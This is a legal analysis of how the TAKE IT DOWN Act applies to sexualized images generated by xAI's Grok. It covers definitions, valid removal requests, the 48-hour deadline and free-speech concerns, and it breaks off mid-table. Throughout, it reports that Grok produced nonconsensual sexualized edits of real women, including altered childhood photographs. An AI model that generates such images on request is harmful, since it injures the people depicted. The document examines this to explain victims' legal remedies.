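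Two possible legal protections would not help xAI or X much. The first, Section 230, does not apply to federal criminal prosecutions. The second is a defense for those who only provide access or a connection to a network they do not control, typically an internet provider whose customer posts a deepfake. Congress enacted this defense in 1996 for some older communications offenses and extended it to the new ban in the Act. It does not cover creating the content, and a separate exception denies it to anyone who provides access to an offending system that they own or control. X Corp. controls X, and Grok creates the pictures, so neither X Corp. nor the AI companies look like mere access providers.

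The defense also suggests that Section 2 can apply to companies as well as individual users. Internet providers would not need protection from the charge if a company could never "knowingly publish" an image. This is not decisive, because the defense already applied to neighboring offenses in the same statute and Congress may have extended it out of caution.

### What prosecutors have done

In January, three of the Act's authors in Congress asked the Justice Department to investigate, but their letter said only that Grok's images "may violate" the Act (Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean, *Dean, Klobuchar, and Salazar Demand DOJ Investigation*, 2026). They cited an analysis of a single day, 5 to 6 January, when Grok generated about 6,700 sexually explicit or suggestive images an hour, against an average of 79 for the five other leading sites. The lawmakers may have been careful because "suggestive"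 is a much looser category than the Act's. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated abuse images, was equally cautious. In the news report *Grok is undressing children*, she described the companies' own liability as "uncharted territory".

The first person convicted under the Act, in April 2026, was a user, James Strahler, 37, of Columbus, Ohio. According to Gizmodo, he had used more than 120 AI platforms and models to make and distribute sexual images of women and minors. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge later sentenced him to 15 years. His crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalties under the Act alone, which sets much lower maximums for each offense. Because Strahler distributed the images himself, the case did not raise the question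 of who counts as the publisher when a chatbot posts a picture.

Federal action has also reached beyond individual users to websites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department seized domains that it says people had used to publish forged nude images and videos of women. Still, seizing a domain doesn't require a jury to find that the site's operator knew about each image, and a site devoted to deepfake pornography is a much easier target than a general social network with a chatbot that posts on request.

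## Which images the Act covers

Section 3 requires X to remove a reported picture only if it is an "intimate visual depiction." Congress defined that term by what an image shows, not by how badly it humiliates the person in it. The Act therefore covers some of the pictures St. Clair describes, but probably not the first one she found, in which Grok had put her and two friends in bikinis.

### What an image has to show

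The definition comes from a 2022 law that also gave people a right to sue over disclosed intimate images. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a picture or video of an identifiable person is an intimate visual depiction if it shows any one of these:

- the person's "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple";
- sexual fluids on the person's body or coming from it;
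- the person "engaging in sexually explicit conduct".

The person in the image must be recognizable by face, likeness or some other feature, such as a birthmark. St. Clair easily meets this requirement because users started from real photographs of her. An image from a public place counts only if the person did not voluntarily display what it shows or did not consent to the sexual conduct. This limit hardly matters for deepfakes. Even if the original photograph of St. Clair was taken in public, she never displayed the nudity that software added.

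The third item contains a drafting mistake. Congress numbered it as part of the clause on sexual fluids, so on a literal reading an image of intercourse would qualify only if it also showed fluids. But that reading makes the clause ungrammatical and the item redundant, since any image with fluids on or from the body would already qualify. The Congressional Research Service treats sexually explicit conduct as sufficient on its own, and a court would very likely do the same. A criminal defendant could still argue for the literal reading under the rule of lenity.

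The 2022 law takes its meaning of "sexually explicit conduct" from the federal child pornography statutes. The main definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, covers actual or simulated intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and "lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals, or pubic area of any person". The word "simulated" matters for deepfakes because the people in them did none of the things shown. The 2022 law also refers to a stricter definition, parts of which require that a viewer can see the genitals or pubic area. That definition applies only to computer images that look like a real minor, so pictures of St. Clair as an adult should fall under the main one.

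### The images St. Clair alleges

The classifications below are provisional because they rest on short descriptions in the complaint and in interviews. In January, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, said in *Grok is undressing children* that she could not tell whether Grok's images were "actually crossing the line into actual nudity and sexual situations".

| Alleged image | Under the definition | What decides it |
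| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bikini | Outside | The bikini covers the listed body parts |
| Bikini reduced to thread | Arguable, probably covered | Whether a thread leaves a listed body part "uncovered" |
| Explicit pose | Covered if it shows a sex act, otherwise arguable | Whether a clothed pose can be a "lascivious exhibition" |
| Depicted sexual fluids | Covered | Nudity is not required |
| Bikini with hateful symbols | Outside | The symbols are irrelevant to the definition |
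| Edit of a childhood photograph | Depends on the image | Whether it shows nudity or swimwear |

Most lawyers who have commented think the Act probably doesn't cover ordinary bikini pictures. Molander's *Undressing the Law* quotes Alexandra Yelderman, a professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, who thinks "merely suggestive material" and bikini pictures would not seem to count. Samir Jain told CyberScoop that a nude image may qualify but an image of someone in a bikini may not. In the same article, Amy Mushahwar, a privacy lawyer at Lowenstein Sandler, said the definitions "are not favorable to what we're dealing with right now".

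Under the Act, a digital forgery must be an intimate visual depiction, and a fake picture of someone in a bikini is not one. The ban on digital forgeries therefore does not help people whom Grok put in bikinis or lingerie, although CyberScoop suggests they could rely on it.

According to The Independent, the complaint also alleges that Grok put St. Clair, who is Jewish, in a string bikini covered with swastikas. The Act does not cover this image either, for the same reason. The picture is deeply humiliating, but the Act has no category for humiliating images. Under the criminal ban, harm and, in cases involving minors, intent to humiliate matter only if an image meets the definition. Users also had Grok add tattoos to the thread picture or change her weight, but those changes don't affect its classification.

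*Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts that Grok's bikini photos can do serious harm without meeting the federal threshold, and recommends using harassment and cyberstalking laws against them. Those laws may reach a user who repeatedly targets one woman, but they do not give her a right to have the images removed within 48 hours. Feldman's *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime* (2026) calls on Congress to expand the Act to any misappropriation of a person's likeness. Such a law would cover both kinds of bikini picture, and could also cover much political satire. Feldman believes Congress could write it consistently with the First Amendment, but the exceptions would have to be wide.

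#### A bikini reduced to thread

The complaint quotes a user's request to "put the girl in a bikini made out of floss", which Grok allegedly carried out. St. Clair told Fortune that some pictures showed her with "nothing covering me except a piece of floss" and that in others she appeared to be topless.

Congress did not define "uncovered". X could argue that a body part with anything across it is covered. That argument might succeed for a nipple hidden by a thread, but floss would leave most of the pubic area bare, and the definition does not require a body part to be completely exposed. If the picture looked as she describes, it probably qualifies. Whether the pictures in which she seems to be topless qualify depends on whether the nipple is visible or hidden by hair, an arm or the edge of the frame.

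Transparent fabric is a closer question. Padilla reports in *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* that Grok would not show people naked but followed instructions to put women in strings and dental floss, and that one user asked for "a very transparent mini-bikini". See-through fabric covers the body without concealing it. A court that focused on the law's purpose would probably treat the body as uncovered, but one that relied on dictionary definitions might not.

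It is also unclear whether Grok made any fully nude images of St. Clair, which the Act would cover. Bloomberg Law reports that the complaint alleges altered photographs showing her naked, but People Daily's *Elon Musk's baby mama sues over explicit images generated by Grok* quotes the phrase "virtually nude", which suggests that she was partly covered.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Padilla that many of the skimpy bikini photos could be illegal, and urged people to submit removal requests. This may not contradict Yelderman, because a "skimpy" bikini made by Grok could be little more than string. Submitting requests also makes practical sense, because platforms will want to avoid penalties and may remove questionable pictures without arguing about the definition.

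Section 3 of the Act protects a platform from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. Miers argues that this gives platforms a strong incentive to remove too much. But the protection applies only when the circumstances make it apparent that someone unlawfully published an intimate image, which would be difficult to claim for an ordinary bikini picture. A platform that prefers to leave a borderline picture up also has no obligation to use the protection.

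#### Explicit poses and sexual fluids

Baldocchi quotes the complaint's allegation that Grok showed St. Clair "in sexually explicit poses", which could describe different kinds of pictures. The Act covers a picture in which she appears to have intercourse, even if she is dressed, because simulated intercourse counts and the main version of the definition does not require nudity. People Daily quotes another passage that refers to "sex positions". Those pictures would be covered if they showed a sex act, but perhaps not if they showed only a posture associated with one.

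For the Act to cover a picture of her alone and clothed, the picture would have to be a "lascivious exhibition" of the pubic area. Her clothes would not automatically rule that out. Congress declared in 1994 that such an exhibition "is not limited to nude exhibitions" and need not show the outline of the body through clothing, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The 2022 law uses the same definition, so the declaration arguably applies there too.

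But Congress made the declaration about laws that protect children. A court would probably hesitate to apply it to adults, because many lingerie advertisements might then contain "sexually explicit conduct", and the requirement that body parts be "uncovered" would matter much less. The claim that a suggestive pose in underwear is "sexually explicit conduct" is therefore arguable at best.

The Act most clearly covers the pictures that allegedly show sexual fluids on St. Clair. Its definition includes fluids on "any part of the body", so her clothing doesn't matter. *Grok is undressing children* likewise concludes from its interviews that images appearing to show semen could violate the Act. X's only real argument would be that the liquid in a particular picture was not a sexual fluid.

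### Sexualized images of minors

The complaint describes altered childhood photographs of St. Clair as showing her in swimwear in one passage and nude in another. A nude image would meet the Act's definition and very possibly fall under older, harsher laws as well.

Federal child pornography law covers a picture that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A person counts as an identifiable minor if someone used an image of them as a minor to make the picture. The law can therefore cover an edited photo of St. Clair as a minor even though she was an adult when users asked for the edits. The picture must show one of the acts the law lists or a lascivious exhibition, so nudity alone does not always qualify.

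Pfefferkorn explains in an interview, *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), that altering a real child's image in this way has been a federal crime for 30 years. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects entirely virtual images of children who do not exist, unless they are obscene. Appeals courts have mostly refused to extend that protection to altered images of real children, because these images invade the child's privacy and cause psychological harm even if no physical abuse took place. A separate federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers obscene images, including computer-generated pictures.

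Swimwear images are harder to bring under any of these laws. Yelderman says that depictions of minors in bikinis "might not qualify as child pornography under current case law". Courts decide whether a non-nude image is lascivious with the Dost test, a list of factors from a 1986 case, including the pose, the setting and whether the image focuses on the genital area. Under the 1994 declaration, an image is not automatically lawful because its subject is clothed, but an edit that only changes someone's clothes may well not count as lascivious. Lawyers still dispute the test's limits, and Burgess (2025), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court whether a lascivious exhibition can include a video of a minor going about an ordinary bathroom routine.

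*Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, goes too far when it describes all of the roughly 23,000 images in CCDH's estimate as child sexual abuse material, because the estimate includes swimwear pictures, many of which the legal definition would exclude.

Section 2 of the Act exempts child pornography from its offenses, which leaves such images to older statutes with much heavier sentences. Section 3 has no such exemption, so after a valid request X would still have to remove an image that is both child pornography and an intimate visual depiction.

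The Act also lacks the rule about images that show a current adult as a minor. It defines a minor as someone under 18, and its offense for minors applies to a person "who is a minor". So if prosecutors used Section 2 over an old photograph of a woman who is now 27, they would probably have to charge the adult offense.

### When a fake looks authentic

The criminal ban on deepfakes applies only to a digital forgery, which must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" when a reasonable person views it "as a whole". An image with an odd shadow or a badly drawn finger should still qualify if it looks like a photograph overall, but a cartoon or an obvious collage would not. Realism seems unlikely to be St. Clair's main difficulty, because Grok generally worked from real photographs and kept the person's face, and TheWrap quotes her lawyers calling its altered images of children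 "genuine looking".

Congress applied the test to the depiction, not to the post around it. Miers notes that an image can meet the standard "regardless of whether a viewer actually believed the image was real". Grok's account posted its pictures under a visible instruction to change someone's clothes, so anyone who read the thread knew they were fake. A defendant could still argue that nobody was fooled, but if that were a defense, anyone could avoid the ban by adding the caption "fake".

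A watermark inside the picture is a harder case than a caption, because a reasonable person who views the image as a whole also sees the watermark. But if a small watermark were enough to exempt an image, people could evade the ban almost as easily as if a caption were enough. A thread bikini raises a similar problem, since few people would expect to see a real one. It is probably better to ask whether the image looks like a photograph than whether the scene is likely.

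Miers argues that this test is more flexible than the one in child pornography law, which is whether a synthetic image is indistinguishable from one of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct. The comparison omits that law's separate category for altered images of identifiable minors, which does not use the word "indistinguishable." The older law is therefore less demanding than the Act in this respect for a picture made from a real child's photograph.

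### Does Section 3 cover deepfakes at all?

Section 2 has one set of offenses for intimate visual depictions and another for digital forgeries. Section 3 requires platforms to remove intimate visual depictions but does not mention digital forgeries. The day after President Trump signed the Act, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that if the two terms refer to different things, platforms would have to remove real intimate images but not fake ones. Section 3 would then not cover anything St. Clair reported.

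The narrow reading relies on the courts' ordinary presumption that Congress uses a term consistently within a law and means something different when it uses a different term. Congress wrote "digital forgery" repeatedly in Section 2, so it could easily have written it in Section 3.

The history of the 2022 law gives this reading some support. That law does not mention altered images, and NAAG's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* calls its application to them unsettled. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created a separate term, "intimate digital depiction", for pictures made or altered with AI. Its sponsors may have believed that the existing term did not cover such pictures, or they may have wanted to remove any doubt.

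On the broad reading, a digital forgery is one type of intimate visual depiction. The Act's definition strongly supports this, because it begins by describing a digital forgery as "any intimate visual depiction" created by technological means. The heading of the other set of offenses refers to "authentic" intimate visual depictions, and the adjective would be unnecessary if every intimate visual depiction were authentic.

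Other parts of the text support the same reading. Under Section 2, consent to the creation of an image does not establish consent to its publication. This rule applies to both sets of offenses but uses only the term "intimate visual depiction". Congress used the same term in the list of exceptions for digital forgeries. The definitions that govern Section 3, which CustomsMobile reproduces, include "digital forgery" even though Section 3 never uses it. But that definition could also support the opposite reading, since it shows that Congress had the term available and left it out of Section 3.

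Even if intimate visual depictions already include fakes, the separate offense for fakes isn't redundant, so it doesn't support the narrow reading. The two offenses have different elements. For an authentic image of an adult, prosecutors must show that someone obtained or created it in circumstances where the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy. That requirement makes little sense for a deepfake based on a public photograph, so for forgeries Congress replaced it with lack of consent to publication.

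The broad reading, under which the removal duty covers deepfakes, is much better. It also fits the Act's full name, which includes the phrase "Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes."

Legal writers who have discussed Grok since January mostly assume the broad reading without arguing for it. In The Akron Legal News, Wayne Unger, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, described intimate visual depictions and computer-generated ones as two categories but treated the removal process as available for both. Radzat-Lockwood, on an American University law journal's blog, also assumes that X must remove sexual deepfakes after a report. Miers, a severe critic of the Act, reads Section 3 as covering images "real or fake".

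Section 3 does not repeat the requirement that a fake be indistinguishable from an authentic image. Under the broad reading, a crude fake nude might therefore qualify for removal even though nobody could be prosecuted for publishing it. A court could avoid this odd result by limiting Section 3 to authentic images and digital forgeries. The choice of reading should not matter for pictures as realistic as those St. Clair describes.

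The FTC's guide for businesses lists digital forgeries among the covered images, including those created or altered with AI. The FTC (2026) also used the phrase "real or fake" in its 19 May announcement. Its staff have since prepared a warning letter for "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. In the letter, they tell the recipient that they have reason to believe the site is a covered platform and has failed to provide a removal process, but that this is not a formal determination.

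A court would not have to accept the agency's view of Section 3, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes. Even so, the narrow reading is the weaker of the two arguments, and a platform that relied on it to refuse to remove an explicit deepfake would risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. X would have a far better chance of defending a refusal to remove an ordinary bikini picture, because that defense does not depend on whether the picture is real.

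## What makes a removal request valid

Section 3 of the Act does not require X to remove an explicit deepfake, even one that meets the Act's definition, until someone sends a "valid removal request". Congress did not define that phrase, but it specified what a request must contain, who may send it and how, so the sensible reading is that a request is valid if it meets those conditions.

### The four written elements

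Under the text that U.S. Congress passed, a request must include, in writing:

- the physical or electronic signature of the person in the image, or of someone authorized to act for them;
- an identification of the image, with "information reasonably sufficient" for the platform to find it;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image "is not consensual", with any relevant information that would help the platform determine this;
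- contact information for the person or their representative.

The elements of a valid request are not hard to supply. A typed name should be enough for a signature, because American law accepts almost any mark that a person adopts with the intent to sign. A link to the post is the obvious way to identify an image. A description such as "the pictures of me on Grok's account" would probably not have been enough in early January, when the account was posting about 20,000 images an hour. For a deepfake, the required statement can be a sentence or two saying that the picture is fake and that the person never agreed to its publication.

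The four required elements of a removal request do not include an oath, an identity document or an argument that the image meets the statutory definition. ZwillGen's *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform?* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the elements as information that lets a platform verify who is asking. This seems generous, since a typed name and an email address prove very little. National Law Review's *FTC’s TAKE IT DOWN Act Stakeholder Letter Signals Heightened Compliance Priority* (2026) suggests that platforms may need identity and authorization checks, but the Act does not pause the 48-hour clock during these checks.

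Only the person depicted or an "authorized person" can send a valid request. A lawyer clearly qualifies if the client has agreed. The friend who texted St. Clair about the first picture would have needed her permission to send one. Congress did not say what proof of authorization a platform may ask for.

Some platforms ask for more than the Act does. Discord tells people that the law requires them to give their country of residence, though Section 3 doesn't mention it. Pressable, a web hosting company, warns in its *Take It Down Act Notice* that requesters may have to confirm an additional good-faith statement, which is meant to reduce misuse. Locals' *Notice Process for Reporting of Nonconsensual Intimate Visual Depictions* covers only deepfakes that nobody could tell from an authentic image, a condition that Section 3 does not contain. A covered platform would struggle to justify rejecting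 a request only for failing to meet one of these extra conditions, because Congress let platforms design the process but set the contents of the request itself.

### Three messages compared with the list

The messages below resemble the ones St. Clair says she or her lawyers sent. The table treats them as if they had reached X after the removal duty began.

| Requirement | Public reply telling Grok to stop | Ordinary report through X's menu | Lawyer's letter with links |
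| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | Doubtful, only an account name | No | Yes, the lawyer's |
| Location of the image | Yes, if the reply is under the post | Yes, the report is tied to the post | Yes |
| Statement of non-consent | Yes, if she says she did not consent | Partial, a menu category | Yes |
| Contact details | Doubtful, only an account name | Probably, through her account | Yes |
| Sent through X's process under the Act | No | No | No |

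Another problem with the public reply is that "stop" applies to future pictures, while Section 3 requires a request to remove an existing one. St. Clair also asked for removal, but she made that request in a reply to a chatbot's account, which is not a submission to X.

An ordinary report on X has most of the necessary information, and X could easily contact a logged-in user, but the report lacks a signature and a good-faith statement because the reporting tool is for anyone who thinks a post breaks the rules, including strangers. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went through the reporting steps on seven large platforms between February and May 2026. They found that people often face several routes with little guidance on which to use, and argue for a "no wrong door" principle, under which every route leads to the same help. Under the Act, choosing the wrong route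 could mean that the 48-hour deadline never starts.

The lawyer's letter contains all four elements and fails only because the lawyer did not send it through X's process. The duty applies to a request made "using the process", so it would be difficult for a court to ignore this condition, even though it may seem petty. The lawyer can solve the problem in minutes by submitting the same links through the form. The defense would be much weaker for a platform with no working form, since failing to provide one is itself a violation. The FTC invites people to report a platform if they cannot find its removal process or if the process is broken.

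The removal duty in Section 3 depends on a valid request, not on whether the company knows about the image. A company whose moderator comes across an explicit deepfake has no duty under Section 3 to remove it, but once a valid request arrives, the deadline runs even if nobody at the company has read the request or seen the image. An invalid request can still make a company aware of an image, so a detailed letter could become important evidence in a prosecution under the criminal ban. X's alleged email telling St. Clair that it had found no violation is evidence that X had considered some of the images, but not that she had made a valid request.

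A platform can act on knowledge alone. Bluesky says in its *Take It Down Act Notice* that it has always removed such images whenever it identifies them, without requiring a signed report.

### X's form

X's help page *US Take It Down Act* describes two ways to make a request. A user can open the menu on a post, choose "Private or Non-Consensual Content" and then "Report content under the US Take It Down Act", and fill in the form. Anyone can also open the form in X's Help Center, and people in the United States do not need an X account to use it. X promises to remove "violative" images within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the requester the outcome.

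Being able to file a request without an account is particularly useful in a case like St. Clair's. xAI has argued that she accepted its terms of service by asking Grok to remove images, and people who must open an account to complain could face a similar argument. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* points out that account requirements also slow down people in distress and, where a site verifies users' ages, may force them to hand over sensitive personal information.

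The form does seem to exist. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, which reviewed 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May, found the option in X's app. That doesn't show that the form works, however. Indicator adds that X failed to remove the deepfake nudes that researchers flagged in a 2024 test of its reporting system.

X's help page covers images created or altered with AI, and pictures of a person in "an intimate or sexual context". That phrase is broader than the statutory definition and could describe some of the bikini pictures. But Harlan and colleagues found that X's general policy on nonconsensual nudity still referred to images "taken" without consent and did not mention AI. Reviewers might therefore reach different decisions depending on whether they relied on the help page or the general policy.

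The FTC recommends that platforms let people make a request directly from the photo or video and make it easy for people without accounts to submit one. It also says platforms should explain any refusal and give each request an identifying number, so that the requester, the platform and the police know they are discussing the same image. The text of Section 3 doesn't require these features, only a clear and conspicuous notice, in plain language, of how to submit a request. X promises on its page to tell requesters the outcome, but not to give them an identifying number. If each of her reports had been numbered, St. Clair could have shown which ones X rejected and when.

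### A worked request

Suppose that on 10 June 2026 an X user posts two pictures of Maria Lopez, an adult with no X account. One is a real photograph of her at a wedding. The other is a copy that the user has altered with AI so that she appears topless. A friend sends her the link, and she opens the form in the Help Center. Whatever X calls its fields, her request should contain the following:

- Signature: Maria Lopez, typed, with the date.
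- Image: the link to the post, followed by "the second of the two pictures".
- Statement: "I am the woman in this picture. I believe in good faith that this user published it without my consent. Someone used AI to alter a photograph of me at a wedding, where I was fully dressed. I never agreed to the altered picture or to its publication."
- Contact details: her email address and telephone number.

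Lopez specifies the second picture because the Act does not cover the first. The sentence about the wedding helps a reviewer tell whether she had posed for the picture. If her lawyer submitted the form instead, the lawyer would sign it, give the firm's contact details and state that Lopez had authorized the request.

Lopez should keep a copy of the request, the link and the time she submitted it. Anyone who files from an X account should also check the post while logged out to see whether it is still up. Harlan and colleagues report that X hides reported content from the person who reported it while others can still see it.

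If the user posts a different altered picture the next day, Lopez has to send another request. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn calls this burden undeniable, but thinks a request may be the only way for a platform to know that a picture is not lawful, consensual pornography.

### The danger to lawful speech

The main objection to Section 3 is that requests are too easy to make. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Congress for changes to protect lawful speech and did not get them. The Center for Democracy and Technology and other civil liberties groups raised similar concerns. Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Criticism also comes from outside free speech groups. According to Harlan and colleagues, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, considers the Act "highly susceptible to abuse"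 because it has no safeguards against false complaints.

A platform's reviewer who receives a request to remove a nude picture of a woman can see the nudity but not whether she consented. If the platform wrongly leaves the picture up, it risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088. If it wrongly removes the picture, the Act imposes no penalty and gives the poster no right to appeal. Pfefferkorn describes the result as "remove first, ask questions never". Even if the request had only a one in ten chance of being genuine, leaving the picture up would carry an expected penalty of about $5,300, assuming that the FTC always found out and obtained the maximum. The real risk is much lower because the FTC can't pursue every failure, but removal is still the safer choice.

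Someone could exploit this by falsely claiming to be the person in a picture, or by falsely denying that they had consented to its publication. Pfefferkorn is most worried about sex workers, trans people and political speech. Indicator quotes President Trump telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", citing how people treat him online. Ordinary mockery of a president is not an intimate visual depiction, so a request to remove it would be invalid, but the Act would not punish the person who sent it.

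Even a truthful request can threaten lawful speech. The criminal ban does not apply if what an image shows is a matter of public concern, but Section 3 has no such exception. If a newspaper posted on X an explicit photograph that a politician had sent to a junior employee, the politician could truthfully say he had not consented to its publication. X would then have to remove it, although the newspaper might have committed no crime by posting it.

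### The comparison with copyright notices

American platforms have long handled removal requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that lets copyright owners ask them to take down infringing material. Requests under Section 3 look similar, but the DMCA gives more protection to the person who posted the material.

| | DMCA notice | Request under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
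| Deadline for the platform | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Oath | Under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the copyright owner | None |
| False statements | Damages and legal fees if the sender knew | No penalty in the Act |
| Reply by the person who posted | A counter-notice, which can lead to restoration | None required |
| If the platform ignores it | It can lose its protection from copyright claims | The FTC can seek civil penalties |

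X's *Copyright policy* contains the oath. Ceartas, a company that sells takedown services, warns customers in its guide *How to File a DMCA Takedown on Twitter (X)* that they can be liable for damages if they knowingly file false notices. On paper, then, the DMCA has the safeguards that critics wanted in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The DMCA's oath and penalty have not worked especially well. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes how a false notice briefly took down a news story about a search-marketing firm. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, September 2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts allowed copyright holders to send notices based on a sincere belief in infringement, even an unreasonable and self-serving one. EFF, which represents the news outlet in that case, plans to appeal. If people abuse the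 DMCA despite these safeguards, they will probably try to abuse the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has neither. But the DMCA's record also suggests that copying its rules into the Act would help less than critics hope.

The DMCA's counter-notice process would work particularly badly for intimate images. After a proper counter-notice, the platform generally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Under the same rule, an abuser could get a picture back online just by denying the victim's account, unless the victim could afford a lawsuit. A second review by the platform, with the picture offline in the meantime, would protect lawful posts without creating that problem.

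### The supporters' replies

Supporters mainly argue that delay is a serious harm. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the bill in the Senate, told TIME (2025) that quick removal would spare victims "from repeated trauma". When the duty began, a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) made the same case, saying such images can ruin lives and reputations. This is a good argument for a short deadline, but it doesn't explain why Congress included no penalty for deliberate lies.

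In a more complete argument, Harlan and colleagues want platforms to remove a reported image first and verify the request later, because leaving a real victim's picture online does far more damage than temporarily removing a lawful one. That seems right for most private pictures of private people, but less so for a newsworthy photograph in the week before an election. Their argument also depends on removal being temporary. They call for a strong appeal process and regret that the Act does not require one. The Act does not stop X from offering appeals, but X has little legal reason to do so.

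The objection could also matter in court. The Congressional Research Service says judges might apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test, because the Act regulates images based on their content. The government would then have to show that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. The highest courts of six states have upheld state laws against nonconsensual intimate images, most of them under this test. Those decisions support the Act's criminal ban, which has similar limits on intent and public concern, but they support Section 3 much less because the state laws had no comparable removal process. A challenger could point to obvious ways to restrict less speech, such as an appeal or a public-concern exception. If a court struck down Section 3, the criminal ban would remain in force because Congress provided that invalidating one part of the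 Act does not affect the rest.

### Evidence of misuse since May 2026

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a platform removing lawful material because of a false request under the Act. This is only weak evidence that the system is working well, because the Act does not require platforms to publish figures on requests or tell users why their posts were removed. A user might never learn that a false request was the reason. Pfefferkorn has asked platforms to publish how many requests they receive, reject and later reverse, and thought it reasonable to expect these figures by the end of 2026.

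Figures in *Mapping the Burden* show that mistakes and disputed reports were common before the duty began. Reddit received 137,536 reports of nonconsensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and took action in 49.7% of cases. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's users appealed 894,000 decisions about adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored 750,000 of the items, or about 84%. Neither figure measures false requests, because Reddit may have rejected genuine reports, and Meta's total covers all kinds of nudity and only the decisions that users chose to appeal. Meta's restorations do show that an appeals process is useful.

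## What removal within 48 hours requires

The text passed by the U.S. Congress requires a platform to remove the image "as soon as possible, but not later than 48 hours" after receiving a valid request. Within the same period, the platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Removing the reported image is fairly easy to define, but finding copies depends on how well software matches copies of an image, and Grok can produce a new image from the same photograph in seconds.

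### The deadline

The 48 hours are an upper limit. A platform that could delete a picture in ten minutes but lets every request wait until hour 47 has arguably broken the duty to act "as soon as possible". Such a violation would be hard to prove, and the FTC's guidance for businesses mentions only the 48-hour limit.

The 48-hour period starts when the platform receives the request, however long the picture has been up. Congress made no exception for weekends, so if a request arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the platform must remove the picture by 6 p.m. on Sunday.

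Platforms may have a little leeway, because the Act penalizes a failure to "reasonably comply". A company that removed a picture at hour 52 because its systems had been down for half a day could argue that it had complied reasonably. That argument would be much harder to make for a delay of several days. A mistaken refusal doesn't stop the clock. If X had told St. Clair within an hour that a covered picture broke no rule, it would still have had to remove the picture by hour 48.

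A platform that uses all 48 hours may remove a picture after most of its audience has seen it. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how X handles reports, cites earlier research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours and popular hashtags faded after 17 hours. Removal still helps with people who would come across the picture later. Riana Pfefferkorn writes in Techdirt that victims fear the images will come up whenever someone searches for their name, which could affect their education, careers and relationships.

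### What counts as removal

The Act requires platforms to "remove" the image, but its protection for platforms that act in good faith covers "disabling of access to, or removal of" material, which suggests that the two are not quite the same. A court would probably still be satisfied if nobody on the platform could reach the image, since the company may need to keep a copy for the police. Deleting only the post would not be enough if the image file stayed available at its own web address, as CCDH found on X in January.

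It is less clear whether blocking a picture only for American viewers counts as removal. The Act has no geographical exception, but courts generally presume that American statutes apply only within the United States, so X could argue that Congress required only a domestic block.

A warning label clearly does not count as removal, because users can still see the picture with one click. Reducing a post's reach doesn't either. Fewer people see the post in their feeds, but anyone who has the link or visits the account can open it. St. Clair alleges that X applied both measures to her own posts while it left Grok's pictures up.

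Hiding a picture only from the person who reported it also leaves it on the platform, and misleads that person into thinking it has gone. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the MuslimGirl.com founder who sued xAI and X Corp. in November 2026, alleges that X did this to her. According to Bot Mutiny, she learned on or about 2 January that several accounts had asked Grok to alter a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab. She says she reported the altered images to Grok and X at once. By 20 March, 77 days later, X had concealed or removed more of them, but she alleges that some were still public. Her allegations are unproven. Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*, a Brazilian news report, noted the day after she sued that xAI had not commented.

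The core of St. Clair's account is believable, because Harlan and colleagues found that X hides reported content from the person who reported it. Their finding also suggests an innocent explanation, since a platform might do this automatically to spare people from seeing the picture again. But a woman who no longer sees the picture will reasonably think that X has deleted it. The Act would still require X to remove it, and the deadline could pass without her noticing.

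Al-Khatahtbeh's images would make a poor test case for the Act, because its definition doesn't cover images of someone in a bikini, in lingerie or without her hijab. She has asked the court to order the companies to remove reported material within 72 hours of written notice, a day longer than the Act allows for the images it covers.

### A timeline for St. Clair's images

Suppose the duty had already applied in January 2026 and one of the pictures met the statutory definition. Suppose also that St. Clair sent X a valid request at 8 p.m. on Sunday 4 January, the day she learned of the images. Both the request and the hour are invented. None of her known messages clearly qualifies as a valid request.

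| Time | Hours since the request | Position under the Act |
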